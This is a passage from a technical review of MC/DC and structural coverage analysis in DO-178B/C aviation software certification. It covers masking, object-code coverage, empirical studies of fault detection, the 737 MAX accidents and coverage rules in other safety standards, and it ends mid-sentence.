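To show the effect of A, the tester has to keep B false, because (A or B) would otherwise be true whatever A is. The tester also has to keep (C or D) true, because the whole decision would otherwise be false. Tests 1 and 5 meet both needs and differ only in A, so they are the independence pair for A. The other pairs are tests 1 and 3 for B, tests 2 and 4 for C, and tests 2 and 3 for D.

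At least five tests are necessary when only one condition may change within a pair. If each test is a point and each independence pair is a line between two points, four conditions need four lines. These lines cannot form a closed loop, because going around it would return every condition to its starting value. Any condition that changed along one line would have to change back along another, and each condition has only one line. Four lines that form no loop connect at least five points. In this example, they form a chain through tests 5, 1, 3, 2 and 4. By the same argument, a decision with n conditions needs at least n + 1 tests. That number is usually enough, whereas trying every combination of n independent inputs takes 2ⁿ tests.

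A decision with 36 inputs has 2³⁶, or about 69 billion, possible input combinations. At 100 tests a second, trying them all would take nearly 22 years. A set of 37 tests would take less than half a second. Decisions this large are rare. Hayhurst and colleagues give figures for all 20,256 logical expressions in five pieces of level A equipment from two aircraft models in 1995. About 81% had only one condition, in which case MC/DC adds nothing to decision coverage. Only 42 had more than 15 conditions, and two of those had 36 or more.

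Developers nevertheless found the criterion burdensome. Hayhurst and Veerhusen's *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* cites a 1999 survey of the aviation software industry in which more than 75% of respondents said the criterion was difficult to meet and 74% said the cost was substantial or nearly prohibitive.

MC/DC checks how tests exercise a program's logic, but largely does not check the numbers in it. The comparison "altitude < 800" is one condition, and it only has to come out true once and false once. Tests at 600 and 1,000 feet do this, but they would give the same results if the programmer had typed 700 or 900. To check the figure, Hayhurst and colleagues recommend testing at the limit, slightly below it and slightly above it. Good requirements-based tests would include these values anyway, but coverage analysis would not reveal that they were missing.

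### Unique-cause and masking MC/DC

The independence pairs so far follow the unique-cause form of MC/DC, the only form DO-178B describes. Only the condition of interest may change between the two tests, so if the outcome changes, that condition is responsible. The advantage is that nobody needs to study the logic of the decision.

Some decisions make this impossible. In (A and B) or (A and C), the standard counts each appearance of A as a separate condition, and no test can change one A without changing the other. The same problem arises when a decision contains both "altitude < 800" and "altitude ≥ 800", because one is always true when the other is false.

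The masking form solves it by using some inputs to hide the effect of others. A false input to an "and" makes the result false whatever the other inputs are, and a true input to an "or" makes the result true. Other conditions may therefore change between the two tests, provided that the logic prevents them from affecting the outcome. In (A and B) or (A and C), a tester can set B to true and C to false. The second half is then false whatever A is, so any change in the outcome must come from the first A.

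Masking also gives the tester more choice. In (A or B) and (C or D), each condition has three possible independence pairs under the unique-cause form and nine under masking. Sometimes fewer tests are enough. The following four satisfy the masking form for this decision, with the values listed in the order A, B, C, D:

- FFTF, with the outcome false
- TFFF, with the outcome false
- TFTF, with the outcome true
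- FTFT, with the outcome true

FFTF and FTFT form the pair for B. C and D also change, but (C or D) stays true, so they cannot have caused the change in the outcome. Hayhurst and colleagues say the two forms generally need the same number of tests, while Chilenski found in a theoretical analysis that masking can need fewer, as it does here. He also calculated that masking detects errors almost as well as the unique-cause form, and recommended it as the standard version because it is easier to apply. The CAST members at a February 2001 meeting agreed that masking should be acceptable, and the definition in DO-178C covers both forms.

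Thinking about masking can reveal errors that the test results do not. Hayhurst and colleagues describe a requirement that Z be true when A is true and exactly one of B and C is true, or A and (B xor C). The programmer types B instead of A:

```
Z := B and (B xor C);
```

The tester has four tests:

| A | B | C | Expected Z | Actual Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | F | T | F | F |
| T | F | F | F | F |
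| T | T | F | T | T |
| T | T | T | F | F |

The program passes all of these tests, which would also give full MC/DC if the code were correct. In the code as written, however, a false B hides the result of the "xor", so the first two tests provide no evidence about that operator, and the analysis reports that tests of it are missing. The engineer should find the mistake when going back to the requirement to write a missing test. The cause of the gap is a coding error, which is not one of the four causes in the usual list.

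### How the way code is written changes the result

Two programs that always give the same output can need different tests for MC/DC. Hayhurst and colleagues illustrate this with two short statements:

```
A := B or C;
E := A and D;
```

They are logically equivalent to one longer statement:

```
E := (B or C) and D;
```

The tests TFT, FTF and FFT, with the values in the order B, C, D, satisfy MC/DC for the two-statement program. In the first statement, B and C take the values TF, FT and FF, which MC/DC requires for an "or". A is then true, true and false, so A and D take the values TT, TF and FT in the second statement, which MC/DC requires for an "and".

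The tests do not satisfy MC/DC for the single statement, because C is true only in FTF. D is false in that test, so E is false whatever the value of C, and no test shows that C can affect E. Adding FTT shows this, since it differs from FFT only in C and gives a different value of E. The single statement has three conditions and needs four tests, while three are enough for the shorter statements.

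Hayhurst and Veerhusen give another case. MC/DC requires only three of the four possible tests for A xor B, but it requires all four if the programmer writes the same function as (A or B) and not (A and B).

A developer could take advantage of this by splitting long expressions into short ones. More extremely, the developer could pack many true-or-false values into the bits of one number and combine them with operations on the whole number. Some engineers have argued that such operations are arithmetic and therefore exempt from MC/DC. Hayhurst and colleagues reject this, because a company could then avoid the criterion entirely by adopting a coding rule. They require tests of each bit that represents a condition. *The Effect of Program and Model Structure on the Effectiveness of MC/DC* (Gay, Rajan and colleagues, 2014) reports experiments on how program structure affects the criterion's ability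 to find faults.

The way code is written also determines whether coverage reveals an unintended function. When the number that silences the horn has its own branch, statement coverage finds it. But the programmer could have put the same check inside the decision:

```
horn := (altitude < 800) and (left_idle or right_idle)
        and not gear_safe and (bus_word /= 16#5EED_1A7E#);
```

The symbol "/=" means "is not equal to". One test now gives full statement coverage, and two give full decision coverage, even if no test uses the special number. Only MC/DC requires a test in which the last condition is false, so only it reveals the gap. The horn is level C software, and at that level the hidden function would go undetected.

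An unintended function can also escape MC/DC if it is in the data. Suppose the horn gets louder as the aircraft descends, and the program looks up the volume in a table with one entry for each foot of altitude. If the entry for 437 feet is mistakenly zero, the horn is silent at that height. Every test that sounds the horn runs the statement that reads the table, and that statement contains no condition, so the tests can reach 100% on every criterion without reading the faulty entry. Structural coverage is therefore evidence only against unintended functions that would have their own structure in the code.

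### Object code and connections between components

The aircraft runs object code, but at levels A to C the developer may measure coverage on the source code. The two measurements can differ because a compiler often turns one source statement into several instructions, some of which run only in certain cases. Hayhurst and colleagues cite an estimate that tests covering every source statement in a modern, logic-heavy program might cover 75% or less of the object code.

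For level A software, the developer must therefore check whether the compiler has produced any object code that does not trace directly to the source, and verify that any such code is correct. Hayhurst and colleagues say it is a common misconception that the developer must then achieve MC/DC on the object code. The additional work applies only to the untraceable parts. In *Tool-Supported Structural Coverage Analysis for DO-178C Compliant Software*, Brauer, Dahlweid and Peleska (2015) describe a tool they developed for an Airbus control system that helps find these parts. Certification authorities accepted their method for level A.

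A developer may instead measure coverage on the object code, but must show that the result is equivalent to coverage of the source. Many engineers once assumed that this was simple for programs with short-circuit logic, in which the computer stops evaluating a decision as soon as the outcome is certain. Each condition in such a program becomes a conditional jump, so they thought that tests that made every jump go both ways would guarantee MC/DC.

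Chilenski and Kurtz showed that taking every jump both ways does not guarantee MC/DC. The tests TFT, FTF and FFT for (B or C) and D provide a counterexample. In TFT, B is true, so the computer skips C and then finds D true. In FTF, B is false, C is true and D is false. In FFT, B and C are both false, so the computer stops before checking D. Together, the tests take every jump both ways, but they do not show that C can affect the outcome.

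Chilenski and Kurtz also compared the two kinds of measurement more generally and found that neither was better overall. Each can detect some missing or surplus code that the other cannot. They concluded that for certain features of object-oriented languages, where the compiler adds instructions that the programmer did not write, developers need either to use both measurements or to trace object code to source at levels B and C as well.

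The remaining requirement covers data coupling, where one component depends on data it does not fully control, and control coupling, where one component influences whether or when another runs. LDRA's *Understanding and Measuring Data Coupling & Control Coupling* quotes the standard as requiring an analysis to confirm that the requirements-based tests have exercised both.

Suppose one component of the landing gear program filters the altitude signal and another decides whether to sound the horn. A tester could feed each component artificial inputs and reach full MC/DC on both. If the filter reports the altitude in metres and the horn component expects feet, the horn will start to sound at about 2,600 feet instead of 800, which is a data coupling fault. If the program runs the horn component before the filter has produced its first reading, that is a control coupling fault. Neither fault shows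 up until the tests run the two components together.

The FAA's *Best Practices for Airborne Software Development Assurance* (2017) describes the two analyses as both necessary and different in type and purpose. Both depend on designers first specifying each component's inputs, outputs and dependencies. If the design does not record that the horn component takes its input in feet, the analyst has nothing to compare the filter's output with.

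## Whether structural coverage finds faults

Supporters of structural coverage claim that it reveals code the tests have not exercised, that tests with high coverage find more faults, and that measuring it makes aircraft safer. Researchers have good evidence that it reveals untested code and mixed evidence that tests with high coverage find more faults. They have almost no evidence that separates the effect of coverage on safety from the effects of everything else aircraft makers do.

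### What coverage revealed in a satellite's software

Aircraft companies seldom publish their test results, so one of the few detailed studies of MC/DC on real aerospace software concerns a satellite. *An Empirical Evaluation of the MCDC Coverage Criterion on the HETE-2 Satellite* (Dupuy and Leveson, 2000) reports tests of the software that kept a small scientific satellite pointing in the right direction. A failure in this software could have ended the mission. The program had about 6,000 lines of C and ten modes, which took the satellite from tumbling after its release to steady pointing in orbit.

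The testing began with black-box tests, which ran the program with a simulator that supplied the position of the sun, the magnetic field and the satellite's own motion. These tests found several errors. One threshold was 1,000 times too high because the number in the code lacked its exponent. In one mode, the program waited the required time before changing modes if one parameter triggered the change, but not if another did.

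They then measured MC/DC and found that most of the code the black-box tests had missed was for handling errors. Nobody had simulated a failed magnetometer, corrupted sensor data, an impossible battery voltage or a clock that jumped backwards after a restart. Some of these checks were not in the specification, so a tester working from it had no reason to test them. They also found limit checks that could never run, which the developers removed.

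The most serious gap concerned the solar panels. The program originally recorded their state as 0 for stowed and 1 for deployed. The developers later gave each of the four panels its own bit, which made the value for "all deployed" 15, but parts of the program still compared the state with 1. After the panels opened, the program therefore kept using figures for how the satellite turns with its panels closed. The two sets of figures were similar enough that the simulated satellite behaved normally. The coverage record showed the error because the comparison was never true.

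Dupuy and Leveson wrote further tests to fill the gaps. The program passed most of them, but one crashed it. When the test selected an invalid magnetometer, the code meant to handle this error used a memory address it had never set. Another test showed that a fault in one sun sensor made the program discard the data from all the sun sensors. This was sensible if the fault was a brief interruption, but not if the sensor had failed permanently.

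The case for MC/DC over weaker criteria is not as strong as the case for measuring coverage at all. Dupuy and Leveson found one problem that only MC/DC required them to test for, and it would have done no damage. Decision coverage would also have exposed the error with the solar panels, though they note that this was luck, because the decision happened to use "or" instead of "and".

Measuring coverage and designing the extra tests took about 40% of all testing time, even with automated tools. Achieving MC/DC was not much harder than achieving decision coverage, because only 11% of the decisions had more than one condition. The programmers had kept decisions simple by nesting "if" statements. Dupuy and Leveson considered this style error-prone, and the faulty delay was in code written this way.

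The study covers only one program and has no comparison group, so it can't show what the testers would have found by putting the same effort into more black-box tests. The original tests also included few of the abnormal inputs that DO-178B requires as robustness cases, and better robustness tests would have reached some of the missed code without coverage analysis. Even so, the testers did not know what they had left out until they measured coverage.

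This use of coverage depends on tools that measure it correctly. In *Software Verification Tools Assessment Study*, done for the FAA, Santhanam, Chilenski and colleagues (2007) tried their prototype set of tests on three coverage tools and found anomalies in all three. Measuring coverage correctly is difficult partly because engineers disagree about the definitions. The study lists ten points that a toolmaker has to settle, including how to treat a condition that appears twice in a decision, or a true-or-false value that never changes.

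If a tool reports a condition as covered when it is not, the developer will not look for the missing test. DO-178B therefore requires developers to qualify a coverage tool (show that it is reliable enough) if they intend to use its results without checking them. The trial was small and is nearly twenty years old. It was meant to find out whether such a set of tests would be useful, and it gives no estimate of how often real projects report the wrong coverage.

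### Whether higher coverage means better tests

To find out whether coverage predicts how many faults a test suite will find, researchers need programs with known faults. They usually create these faults through mutation testing. A mutant is a copy of the program with one small change, such as "<=" in place of "<", and a test suite kills the mutant if at least one of its tests fails on it.

In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) applied this method to five open-source Java programs of between 80,000 and 724,000 lines. They made 31,000 suites of fixed sizes, from 3 to 3,000 tests, by drawing at random from each program's existing tests. They then measured how closely the ranking of suites by coverage matched the ranking by mutants killed, on a scale where 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no relationship.

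When suites of all sizes were compared together, their rankings by coverage and by mutants killed agreed closely, with rank correlations between 0.79 and 0.95. But larger suites both cover more code and kill more mutants. Among suites of the same size, the agreement was usually only low to moderate. For one program, Apache POI, the correlation fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, depending on suite size. For another, Joda Time, it fell from at least 0.80 to almost zero.

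Stricter coverage criteria predicted how well tests found faults no better than statement coverage did. Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that coverage is useful for finding under-tested code but a poor target. They added that the MC/DC requirement in DO-178B may raise costs without necessarily improving quality.

Inozemtseva and Holmes's results are weaker evidence against the aviation requirement than they may appear. They measured what amounts to multiple condition coverage, not MC/DC, and their suites seldom reached high coverage. Even the complete collections of tests ran between 27% and 91% of statements, whereas developers of level A to C software must account for every statement. Some of the earlier studies they reviewed found that coverage began to matter only at high levels, in one case above 80%.

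The way they counted mutants is a further limitation. If a program's full test suite could not kill a mutant, they assumed that the change did not affect the program's behaviour and excluded the mutant. This shortcut is common because checking thousands of mutants by hand is impractical. But it also excludes every fault in code that none of the developers' tests reached, which is the code that coverage analysis is supposed to find.

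*Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (Gopinath et al., 2014), presented at the same conference, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. The study used the existing test suite of each of about 250 Java projects, because developers normally have one suite to judge, not thousands to compare. Across the projects, statement coverage best predicted the share of mutants killed, ahead of branch and path coverage. Adding suite size did not improve the prediction.

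Chen, Gopinath, Holmes and colleagues tried to resolve the contradiction in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (2020). Gopinath and Holmes had previously been on opposite sides of it. They argue that researchers should not treat test suite size as a confounder, an outside factor that influences both coverage and fault detection and so creates a misleading link between them. Developers normally add a test because something is untested, not to reach a number chosen in advance, so a larger suite is partly a result of trying to cover more. Large suites with low coverage and small suites with high coverage are very rare in practice.

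Comparing random suites of equal size therefore answers a question that few developers face. It also makes measures other than coverage look poor. Inozemtseva and Holmes had suggested the share of mutants killed as a possible replacement for coverage, but other researchers tested that measure on 231 real faults and found that it too had little connection with fault detection once they held suite size constant.

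Chen and colleagues used the same 231 faults from the history of real Java programs. For each fault, they built 100 suites by adding tests that increased coverage and another 100 by adding tests that killed more mutants. Suites with higher coverage were more likely to detect the fault, but they were also larger. Suites that killed a given percentage of mutants detected more faults than suites that reached the same percentage of coverage, but they were also much larger.

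Together, these studies suggest that a developer who adds tests to cover more code will usually end up with a better suite. They do not show that coverage alone measures how good a suite is, or that tests chosen to raise coverage are better than the same number chosen another way.

### Tests generated to reach coverage

The studies of Java programs used tests that people had mostly written for reasons other than satisfying a coverage criterion. Tools can also generate tests solely to satisfy a criterion, which is an attractive way to save money when a standard requires that criterion. In *The Risks of Coverage-Directed Test Case Generation*, Gay, Staats and colleagues examined how well such tests work. Four of their seven systems came from the avionics manufacturer Rockwell Collins: two parts of a cockpit display manager, and the vertical and lateral logic of a flight guidance system. The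 others were a NASA model of a space shuttle docking and two parts of a medical infusion pump.

For each system they made 250 mutants and used a model checker, a tool that searches a program's possible states, to generate tests for MC/DC. They compared these tests with random ones of the same total length. They also used coverage to filter random tests, generating 1,000 and keeping only those that increased MC/DC. The table gives the median percentage of mutants that each kind of suite found when the tests checked only the system's outputs.

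| System | Generated for MC/DC | Random, same length | Random, selected by MC/DC | Random, same length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight guidance, lateral | 79.8 | 93.4 | 89.7 | 87.7 |
| Flight guidance, vertical | 59.3 | 78.2 | 81.9 | 76.6 |
| Display manager, part 1 | 18.6 | 36.0 | 34.7 | 34.3 |
| Display manager, part 2 | 79.8 | 86.0 | 90.9 | 88.1 |
| Shuttle docking | 23.3 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Infusion pump manager | 31.6 | 11.3 | 6.9 | 7.3 |
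| Infusion pump alarms | 40.5 | 14.6 | 15.0 | 14.6 |

On all four avionics systems, the tests generated for MC/DC found fewer faults than random tests. They did much better than random tests on the other three systems, where large parts of the program become active only after a particular sequence of inputs that random testing is unlikely to produce, but they still missed more than half the faults there. Using MC/DC to select from random tests gave small improvements on the avionics systems, though the difference for part 1 of the display manager could easily be chance. It made little difference on the other three, where the random tests had covered only about half to two-thirds of what MC/DC requires.

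One reason for the poor results is that a test can exercise a faulty piece of logic without the fault affecting any output. Suppose the landing gear program has one more statement, which mutes the horn while mechanics test the system on the ground:

```
horn_out := horn and not ground_test;
```

A tool could set "ground_test" to true and then show that each thrust lever affects "horn", which is enough for MC/DC to count both levers as covered. If the programmer had typed "and" instead of "or" between the levers, "horn" would be wrong in some of these tests, but the output would be silence in all of them, so they would pass.

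The same thing happened on a larger scale in the vertical flight guidance logic. The MC/DC tests found every mutant when Gay and colleagues checked all the internal variables, but 59.3% when they checked only the outputs. Checking every variable is seldom practical, because someone has to work out the correct value of each one in advance.

The problem also depends on how the programmer arranges the code. If the horn's logic were all in one decision, MC/DC would require tests of the levers with "ground_test" false, because otherwise neither lever could change the outcome. Some of the same researchers had already found that restructuring a program can greatly change the number of tests MC/DC requires. They developed a stricter criterion, observable MC/DC, which also requires each condition's effect to reach an output. Tests generated for this criterion found 97.5% of the mutants in the vertical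 guidance logic, compared with 77.4% for random tests of the same length. These tests are harder to generate, and in the docking and infusion pump systems the tool could satisfy only 51% to 76% of the criterion.

The infusion pump programs also had real faults that their developers had since corrected. Most were omissions. For example, the program had no way to handle simultaneous requests to start and cancel an infusion. When the researchers checked only the outputs of the faulty infusion manager, 1.8% of the tests generated for MC/DC failed, compared with 27.3% of the random tests. The MC/DC tests were often only one or two steps long, so they ended before a fault could affect the output. Gay and colleagues add that coverage cannot be expected to account for missing code.

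These experiments are close to a trial of structural testing, which the committee dropped in 1992, and the results support that decision. They do not test the process in DO-178C, because neither the generated tests nor the random ones came from requirements. Gay and colleagues recommend using coverage after writing the tests, to find what the tests missed. But they think that when a standard requires a certain level of coverage and a tool can produce it automatically, some developers will inevitably use the tool.

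### The safety record

Engineers who defend DO-178B usually point to its record in service. Holloway wrote in 2012 that nobody had attributed a fatal commercial aircraft accident to a software error, and he regarded this as strong evidence that the standard had succeeded. Software has also prevented accidents. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, notes that half of all aviation deaths used to occur when disoriented pilots flew sound aircraft into the ground. Warning systems that depend on software have largely ended such accidents.

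Later writers made similar statements, but with exclusions. Daniels (2014), in *The Efficacy of DO-178B*, said that no accident ascribed to software failure had destroyed an airliner in passenger service. He and Tudor repeated the claim in 2022. He did not count the Warsaw overrun, which destroyed the aircraft and killed two people, because the software had followed its requirements. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, explicitly excluded faulty requirements, which he said are outside the remit of DO-178C. The record therefore supports the claim that certified software follows its requirements, but not the broader claim that software has never contributed to a fatal accident.

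Even a perfect record is weaker evidence of a very low failure rate than it may seem. To explain where the target of one failure in a billion hours comes from, Rushby imagines an aircraft type with 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about 10 million hours in all. If the type had no software failures in that time, the usual statistical rule would show, with 99% confidence, a rate below about five failures in 10 million hours, which is still hundreds of times higher than the target. Modern fleets are larger and fly more, but developers keep changing the software, and hours flown with an old version are only partial evidence about a new one.

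Aircraft software has contributed to one accident with serious injuries and several lesser incidents, by Rushby's count, and he calls some of the flaws egregious. He estimates from the hours such software had flown that recent aircraft software may fail about once in 10 million hours, or more often.

Rushby then uses this figure to estimate how much confidence level A deserves. The probability of failure is at most the probability that the software has a dangerous fault multiplied by the probability that such a fault causes a failure. Aircraft makers test whole systems extensively, although DO-178B gives them no credit for it. If this testing shows that faulty software would fail less than once in 1,000 hours, the estimated failure rate implies about a 1 in 10,000 chance that level A software has a dangerous fault. He presents this only as a possibility. That chance is respectably low, but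 without the extra testing, the chance of a dangerous fault would have to be about one in a billion to meet the target.

Pilots have also prevented software failures from becoming accidents. Daniels gives the example of a Boeing 777 off Western Australia. A unit supplying air and motion data failed, and the aircraft suffered an in-flight upset, an unintended and abnormal change in attitude or speed. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and landed normally. Daniels worries that aviation has relied on automation less than people suppose, and that crews are becoming less able to cope when it fails.

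### The Boeing 737 MAX

The two Boeing 737 MAX accidents, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. A new function in the flight control software moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down when the angle between the wing and the oncoming air seemed too high. It used only one of the aircraft's two sensors for this angle at a time. On both flights that sensor gave a falsely high reading, and the software repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

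As Daniels and Tudor later argued, the fault was in the requirements. A much simplified version of the function shows why structural coverage could not have revealed it:

```
if angle > limit then
   trim := nose_down;
end if;
```

One test with the angle above the limit and one with it below would satisfy statement coverage, decision coverage and MC/DC. Both tests would pass, because the software was required to push the nose down when the reading was high. The code did not check whether the reading was correct. It needed to compare the two sensors, and Boeing added that comparison before the aircraft returned to service. A coverage tool would not have revealed that the comparison was missing, because it measures only how tests exercise existing code.

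The decision to rely on one sensor belonged in the system safety assessment, which has to consider what happens when each input is wrong. DO-178C takes the result as given. The accidents are therefore evidence of a serious weakness in the processes around the standard, but they provide little evidence about how well structural coverage works.

Rushby had pointed out this weakness years earlier. From incident reports and what engineers had told him, he concluded that essentially all failures of flight software came from faulty requirements and none from programming errors. He suggested analysing requirements mathematically and adding simple, independent monitors that check during flight whether the system meets its safety requirements.

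### What coverage contributes

The lack of programming errors in these reports is what one would expect if requirements-based testing and coverage analysis were working. But developers also did many other things, since DO-178B has 66 objectives at level A. Rushby lists several further explanations for the safety record. Investigators study every accident, and their findings lead to changes in the rules. New designs differ only gradually from old ones. A small number of experienced companies build most of the systems, and Boeing and Airbus used to supervise their suppliers closely. Rushby writes of certification under DO-178B that "it is not known exactly how well it works, nor why". In 2015, after DO-178C had replaced it, he repeated that nobody really knows why present practices are effective.

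Comparing software levels might isolate the effect of coverage. Daniels cites a comparison by Andy German, who examined software for the Lockheed C-130J transport aircraft with static analysis, which looks for suspicious code without running it. German found no significant difference in the rate of anomalies between level A and level B. Since the only objective that DO-178B adds at level A is MC/DC, this is evidence against the value of MC/DC. The evidence is weak because it comes from one aircraft and an anomaly in the code does not necessarily cause a failure.

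The committee intended structural coverage as a check on the requirements-based tests, so doubts about how well it predicts fault detection do not settle the matter either. Coverage is most informative when it reveals a gap, as it did with the satellite's solar panels, and someone then finds out why the gap exists. When a tool reaches 100% coverage by generating tests, nobody does this investigation, and the experiments by Gay and colleagues give reason to distrust the figure.

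Rushby adds that MC/DC may be useful for reasons other than finding faults directly. Tests derived from the requirements can reach every branch of the code only if the requirements are about as detailed as the code, so MC/DC forces developers to write detailed requirements. It also exposes code that cannot run. A company that replaced MC/DC with another thorough form of testing might lose both benefits without noticing, because DO-178B does not state the purpose of each objective.

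Daniels similarly worries that companies could drop an objective that matters, because those that want to cut costs argue that some objectives are unnecessary without knowing which ones are. He proposes an experiment on existing open-source software, such as the encryption library OpenSSL. One team would verify it to level D. A second team would verify it to level C and then do the extra work for levels B and A in turn. Both would record the defects they found and the effort they spent. The last step, from B to A, would show what defects MC/DC finds after decision coverage is complete, and how much effort it takes.

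## What other safety regimes require, and what they accept instead of coverage

Engineers in most industries test safety-critical software against its requirements, but few of their standards treat structural coverage as strictly as DO-178C does. Most standards rate techniques as "recommended" or "highly recommended" for each level of criticality, and developers have to justify leaving out a highly recommended one. Carmakers use Automotive Safety Integrity Levels (ASILs) A to D, and the industrial and railway standards use safety integrity levels (SILs) 1 to 4. ASIL D and SIL 4 are the most demanding, whereas aviation's most demanding level is A.

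| Field | Standard or guidance | Status of structural coverage | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | ISO 26262 (2018) | Measurement required, criteria recommended | Highly recommended: statements at ASIL A and B, branches at B to D, MC/DC at D |
| Industrial systems | IEC 61508-3 (2010) | Recommended | Highly recommended: entry points at every SIL, statements from SIL 2, branches from SIL 3, MC/DC at SIL 4 |
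| Railways | EN 50128 (2011), replaced by EN 50716 (2023) | Recommended | In EN 50128, branches recommended at SIL 1 and 2, highly recommended at SIL 3 and 4 |
| Medical devices | IEC 62304 (2006, amended 2015) | Absent | No class |
| Medical devices in the US | FDA guidance (2002 and 2023) | Recommended, with no fixed threshold | More coverage for greater risk |
| Nuclear plants in the US | Regulatory Guide 1.171 (2013) | Every reachable instruction, unless someone approves an exception | Safety-system software |
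| NASA missions | NPR 7150.2D (2022) | Mandatory | 100% MC/DC for all safety-critical components |

### Coverage rules in other industries

ISO 26262, the car standard, is the closest to DO-178C in method. *Multiple Analyses, Requirements Once* (2019) describes the same order of work, in which developers write tests from the requirements and then measure their coverage. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) notes that ISO 26262 explicitly requires evidence about individual software components and about the whole system. For software architecture, the standard adds a weaker criterion, that the tests call each function at least once, and highly recommends it at ASIL C and D (*Assisted Coverage Closure*, 2015). Statement coverage drops from highly recommended to recommended at those levels because stricter criteria take its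 place, as the software company Qt explains. US law does not require carmakers to follow ISO 26262. A third edition is in draft, and ISO (2026) dates the current stage of its Part 8 to 14 October 2026.

IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in general, such as the controller that shuts down a chemical reactor when it overheats. Its coverage table, as reproduced by the testing company Parasoft, contains only recommendations, but in practice they come close to requirements. The 61508 Association (2023), an industry group, publishes a template for assessors under which tests "must" cover all statements from SIL 2 and all branches from SIL 3, unless the developer records a justifiable reason for the gap. IEC (2026) lists the third edition as still in development after voting closed on 13 November 2026, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date.

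The railway standard, EN 50128, works in a similar way, and Qt lists its ratings for branch coverage. The standard's successor, EN 50716, combines it with a separate standard for software on trains and still rates techniques by level.

Medical devices are the main exception. IEC 62304 puts software that could contribute to death or serious injury in class C, but sets no coverage criterion even there. It requires more evidence about the program's internals as the class rises. A class C developer has to document the detailed design of every unit and, where relevant, check things like data flow, fault handling and memory use, while a class A developer doesn't have to verify units separately. *General Principles of Software Validation*, non-binding guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in 2002, calls decision coverage a minimum for most products and insufficient by itself for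 high-integrity ones, but leaves the amount of coverage to the manufacturer's judgement of risk. Under FDA guidance from 2023, makers of higher-risk device software submit their unit and integration tests, while others submit system tests and a summary of the rest.

Nuclear practice varies by country. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guide endorses an older engineering standard, IEEE 1008, whose rule on reachable instructions amounts to statement coverage with exceptions. British regulators want evidence that the developers worked to a high standard, and separate evidence from independent checks on the finished system. At Sizewell B, the operator supplemented statistical tests of the protection software with mathematical analysis of its source code and a comparison of the source code with the object code. IEC (2026) says that the new edition of IEC 61513, the international standard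 for whole control systems, stresses complete and precise requirements derived from the plant's safety goals.

NASA has the strictest coverage rule. A project with safety-critical software must achieve 100% MC/DC on every safety-critical component, however small the project, according to *SWE-219*, a page of NASA's software engineering handbook. Some of the required tests may be impossible, according to NASA's *7.21*, in which case the project lists the gaps and asks the technical authority for a waiver. The rule comes from the edition that took effect on 8 March 2022 and expires five years later (NASA, 2022).

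NASA supports this MC/DC rule by citing similar requirements elsewhere, including DO-178B at levels A or B and IEC 61508 at SIL 1 to 3. Both citations are wrong, because DO-178B requires MC/DC only at level A and IEC 61508 highly recommends it only at SIL 4. Other industries agree less about MC/DC than NASA's list implies.

### Formal proof

Rushby points out that it is hard to justify an alternative method under DO-178C, because the standard gives no explicit reasons for its own methods. The committee did some of the justification for mathematical proof itself in DO-333, a supplement published with DO-178C in 2011.

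Under DO-333, a developer may prove that code meets a requirement instead of testing it. Tests no longer exercise that part of the code, so there is no structural coverage to measure, and the developer must show four other things:

- The proof covers each requirement completely, and the developer has justified every assumption behind it.
- The set of requirements is complete. It specifies an output for every input condition, and the input conditions for every output.
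- The code has no unintended data flow, so outputs depend only on the inputs they should depend on.
- The program contains no extraneous or dead code, and the developer has accounted for any deactivated code.

The landing gear horn shows why proving each requirement is not enough. Suppose the only requirement states when the horn shall sound. A program that sounds the horn all the time meets this requirement, and a proof would confirm it. A complete set of requirements also states when the horn must be silent. The data-flow check would reveal the hidden branch by showing that the horn depends on a number from the data network that no requirement mentions. If a requirement set a minimum volume, a proof would also find the faulty entry for 437 feet in the volume table.

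DO-333 still requires the developer to run tests on the target computer even when using proofs, because a proof about a program relies on assumptions about the machine that runs it. A proof about source code applies to the object code only if the developer shows that the compiler preserved the proven property. The method must also be sound, meaning it never reports a property as true when it may be false. Airbus met conditions of this kind before DO-333 existed, when it replaced unit tests with proofs for some level A software on the A380.

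IEC 61508 has a similar provision. According to The 61508 Association, a developer may reduce a module's tests only to the extent that the proofs can be shown to replace particular test cases, and must still test properties such as performance.

### Operating history

A record of successful use is the substitute for coverage that depends least on the program's internals. DO-178C calls it product service history and allows some credit for it case by case. The developer must consider how long the software has been in service, how similar the old and new uses are, how reliably operators reported problems, and what has changed since. IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 call a similar argument "proven in use".

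IEC 61508 sets a maximum failure probability for each safety integrity level (SIL). The limits apply to a whole safety function, including its hardware, and not directly to software. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) argues that the software still inherits a reliability requirement, and calculates how much failure-free operation would demonstrate it. The same method gives 4.6 billion hours for a failure rate of one in a billion per hour. At 95% confidence, the factor is 3 instead of 4.6. The last column converts the hours to years of running a single copy.

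| Level | Failure probability per hour, below | Failure-free hours for 95% confidence | Failure-free hours for 99% confidence | Years on one copy, for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 460,000 | 52 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 4.6 million | 525 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 46 million | 5,250 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 460 million | 52,500 |

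A product in wide use can reach some of these totals. Ten thousand copies running continuously would accumulate the 46 million hours for SIL 3 in a little over six months. Cars are even more numerous, but *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) gives a tighter limit for them, one incident in a billion hours at ASIL D. A million cars, each driven 400 hours a year, would need eleven and a half years without an incident to support this at 99% confidence. ISO 26262 accepts 70% confidence, which takes about 1.2 billion hours, or three years for the same cars.

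The hours count only if the record meets several conditions. Ladkin and Littlewood require, among other things, that:

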